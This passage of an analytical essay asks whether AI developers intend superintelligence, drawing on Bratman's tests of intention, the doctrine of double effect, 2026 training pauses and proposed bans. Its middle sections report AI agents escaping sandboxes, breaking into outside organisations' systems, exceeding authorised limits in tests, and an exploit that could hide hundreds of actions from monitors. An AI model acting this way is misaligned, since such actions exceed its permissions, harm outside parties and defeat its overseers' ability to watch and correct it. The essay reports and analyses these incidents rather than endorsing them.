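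He finds three differences between them. Terror Bomber has to reason about how to kill the children, for example by finding out when the school is full. Strategic Bomber only has to work out how to destroy the plant.

Terror Bomber also has to reject plans that would prevent the children's deaths. Suppose each pilot could order a useful troop movement elsewhere, but the movement would alarm Enemy into evacuating the children. Terror Bomber can't order it without giving up his original plan, whereas Strategic Bomber can order it and still bomb the plant.

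Finally, if the children move to another building while the planes are in the air, Terror Bomber changes course to follow them, but Strategic Bomber carries on to the plant.

An agent can intend a result and still give it up for a stronger reason, as Terror Bomber would if he ran short of fuel, so one abandoned attempt proves little about intent. Although a company is not a single mind, the tests suit companies fairly well because companies leave records of their targets, their budgets and what they did after a failure.

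Under the doctrine of double effect, the difference between the pilots matters morally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* summarises the doctrine as sometimes allowing a person to cause a death as a side effect of pursuing a good end, but not to kill an innocent person as a means to one. Traditional versions add that the act itself must not be wrong and that the good must be great enough to justify the harm. Critics reply that a pilot deciding whether he may drop a bomb should consider what the bomb will do rather than his own motives. Terror Bomber could also claim that he only needs the children to seem dead until Enemy surrenders, which would make their real deaths a side effect. First Things' *The Use and Abuse of Double Effect* calls it "nonsense to pretend" that people do not intend the means they take. That is true, but it does not answer Terror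 Bomber, who denies that the children's real deaths are his means.

A developer could similarly claim that it wants only cures and that its machine's superiority to every scientist is incidental. That superiority is a means if finding the cures requires it, and a side effect if a less capable machine would find them just as well. In the second case, the developer should be content to build the less capable machine.

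### Pauses and restarts

OpenAI slowed its training twice in 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which the company published on 18 August, gives two reasons for the first slowdown. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and early evidence suggested that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources into safety work.

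The second pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that some agents escaped their sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), moved between systems and reached the live internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October.

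By Bratman's tests, OpenAI did not intend the escapes in July and September, because it reasoned about how to prevent them and gave up training time that conflicted with doing so. It did intend the escapes in its own security exercise, but only as a means of finding weaknesses. By the same tests, it intended to develop more capable models, because after a setback it removed the cause and tried again.

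It is less clear whether the July break-in was foreseen. No one has shown that OpenAI predicted that attack, but it had already defined a "Critical" level of hacking ability, so it had clearly imagined models that could do great damage. Since October, OpenAI could hardly call another escape unforeseen. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

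Accepting a risk is different from accepting a result, however. A driver accepts a small chance of a crash without accepting the crash itself. "Foreseen and accepted" can therefore describe anything from a near certainty to a remote possibility, so accusing a developer of it means little without some idea of how likely the developer thought the result was.

The pauses also have a commercial explanation, because agents that break into other companies' computers bring lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. A company would pause to fix that whether or not it wanted superintelligence. So although the pauses are good evidence that the companies did not want escapes, they are poor evidence of whether the companies want superintelligence. Stronger evidence that a company was not seeking it would be a lasting sacrifice, such as abandoning a profitable line of research because it led towards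 superintelligence. By comparison, the September pause took up about 2 per cent of the time then left before March 2028, OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher.

The office of Bernie Sanders, a Vermont senator who has proposed a ban on superintelligence, takes a harsher view of the companies. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes the office's complaint that AI companies promised to pause if their systems became unsafe but have taken no "meaningful steps". This was an exaggeration even on 3 September, when OpenAI had already paused some of its training. But the quick restart in October supports the milder complaint that the pauses changed how OpenAI trains its models but not whether it builds more powerful ones.

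In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. This again suggests that the misbehaviour was a side effect, and one that OpenAI would not accept in a public product. But an ordinary concern for quality explains the decision equally well, since few customers would pay for an agent that ignores its instructions. Shelving a release also does not stop a company from using the model in its own research, where recursive self-improvement would take place.

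Anthropic's pauses were narrower. In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it reported that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its models had broken into three organisations' systems from misconfigured test environments, so the pauses are evidence that Anthropic did not want the break-ins. But anyone would have stopped tests that went wrong in this way, whatever they thought about superintelligence.

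### Calls for a slower pace

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, is better evidence about the singularity. He wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry", so he at least cannot call it unforeseen. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

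The essay suggests that Amodei foresees the present speed of AI development and accepts it reluctantly. By Bratman's second test, someone who intended that speed would have to reject an agreement to reduce it, but Amodei asks for one. He doesn't propose giving up powerful AI, however, so he still seems to want the technology itself. A more cynical explanation also fits, because a company near the front of a race loses little if everyone slows down together, and calling for caution may win it customers and friendlier regulation. A unilateral slowdown would be stronger evidence that he doesn't intend the speed, although a company that expects its rivals to race has a reason not to try one.

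Employees of AI companies have made their own appeals, including a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, and some have endorsed Sanders's bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly, and that people should not take this gamble. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present course.

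These two people clearly don't want their industry to build a superintelligence now. If their work helps it to do so anyway, they will have foreseen and accepted that result, or perhaps they are staying to prevent it. Their statements are weak evidence of what their employers intend, because a company can aim to build superintelligence while many of its staff regard it as a danger they put up with.

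Automated research comes closest to passing all three of Bratman's tests. OpenAI reasons about how to achieve it, with dated targets and measurements of how much work its agents do. It reaffirmed the 2028 target in September, less than three weeks after announcing its first slowdown, and resumed training after the second. OpenAI wants automated research for the sake of other things, such as cheap intelligence and safety research, so "used as a means" describes it best.

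Cost-cutting is a reasonable alternative explanation for the research intern OpenAI announced in September. Every software company would like to automate its own programming, and most would do so without thinking about self-improving machines. Cost-cutting explains the 2028 system less well, because that system is supposed to choose its own research questions, which makes up little of the cost of research but does much to set its direction.

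### What could stop a developer

Whether a developer wants superintelligence or merely accepts it affects what might persuade the developer to change course. A company that accepts superintelligence only as a by-product of profitable software should be willing to switch to less dangerous software that is equally profitable. A company that wants superintelligence in order to cure disease will switch only if something else would cure disease just as well. People who want superintelligence for its own sake will not accept a substitute, so only the law or a lack of money or chips could stop them.

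A legal ban could depend on purpose, capability or outcome. Suppose a company enlarges a customer-service model and discovers that the model can now design AI better than any person. Under a ban on *trying* to build such a machine, the company has not broken the law. A ban on any system with that ability applies whatever the company intended, but somebody has to test the model to find out whether it has the ability. A ban that depends on an outcome, such as a serious loss of human control, applies only after the harm, which may be good enough for a break-in but is too late for anything people cannot undo.

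A ban based on purpose lets officials act before the machine exists. However, they have to prove what the company was trying to do, and a company could describe a superintelligence project as work on a better assistant.

### What the statement and the bills cover

The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. It had nearly 65,000 signatures, including those of eight Nobel laureates, when the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that released it, listed its supporters. An attached note describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The note does not specify whether this means each human or all of them together.

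The note also describes building such a system as the "stated goal" of many leading companies. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, likewise calls it a "concrete engineering goal". The prohibition is on "development", which could mean either a deliberate project or any work that produces a superintelligence. This vagueness does no harm yet because the statement is a political appeal of about thirty words, but legislators who adopted its wording would have to choose between the two meanings.

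Sanders and Representative Greg Casar define artificial superintelligence by capability. In their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the term covers a system whose abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It also covers a system that somebody could easily modify to reach human performance, so a company could not escape the ban by switching off some of a model's abilities.

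Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, from 23 September, quotes a different definition, under which the system must exceed human performance "across most domains". The change matters because a system that only matches people is an AGI, not a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, and a prosecutor might argue that models already on sale match people across a broad range of tasks. Neither wording specifies whether the comparison is with an average person, the best person or humanity as a whole. Even the part about disempowering humanity concerns what a system could do, so the ban could apply before any disempowerment occurred.

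The bill also covers superintelligence built unintentionally. A new federal agency would monitor advanced systems at every stage and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it found. People who attempt to violate or circumvent the ban would face penalties including up to 20 years in prison. An attempt normally requires intent, so depending on the bill's final text, a company that built a superintelligence by accident might lose the system without anyone going to prison. The bill is unlikely to pass the current Congress.

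Two other bills take different approaches. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes a proposed federal programme to assess systems that might match or exceed human cognition across most domains. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in March, would halt construction of new AI data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI's dangers. The moratorium would restrict an input to AI development, so it would apply regardless of purpose, capability or outcome.

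### "Super intelligence" as another name for AI

On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. These commitments are voluntary and, despite the accord's title, apply regardless of how intelligent a model is.

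The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that, for now, the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one. A spam filter could therefore count as super intelligence. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to send Trump a proposed legal definition, but only Congress can change the statutory definition.

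| Document | What triggers it | Would it cover an unintended superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of October 2025 | "Development": purpose or capability, depending on the reading | Only if capability is the trigger |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Capability | Yes, if a test reveals the system's abilities |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Capability | It might detect one; the trigger is for assessment, not a ban |
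| Data Center Moratorium Act | Construction of data centres | No, though it could make one less likely |
| White House Accord | No threshold; controls apply throughout training and use | Monitors might notice one, but the accord has no ban |
| Executive order on terminology | No threshold; the term means AI in general | No |

The change of name makes purpose harder to judge. Trump told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", which would be a startling goal if he had meant the word in Bostrom's sense. In late November he announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what public companies tell investors, would make the term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) notes that a binding rule could face a challenge on free-speech grounds. If the rule survived,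 every company with an AI product would have to call it super intelligence, so company filings would no longer help a court tell which companies were trying to build a machine that surpasses people.

Even a well-written capability test could miss a case where many companies' systems surpass humanity together but none does alone, because a definition like Sanders and Casar's applies to one system at a time. To prevent that, a law would have to restrict the total amount of AI or something it depends on, as a moratorium on data centres would. No one would need to prove intent under such a law, but it would also hold back companies whose systems came nowhere near superintelligence.
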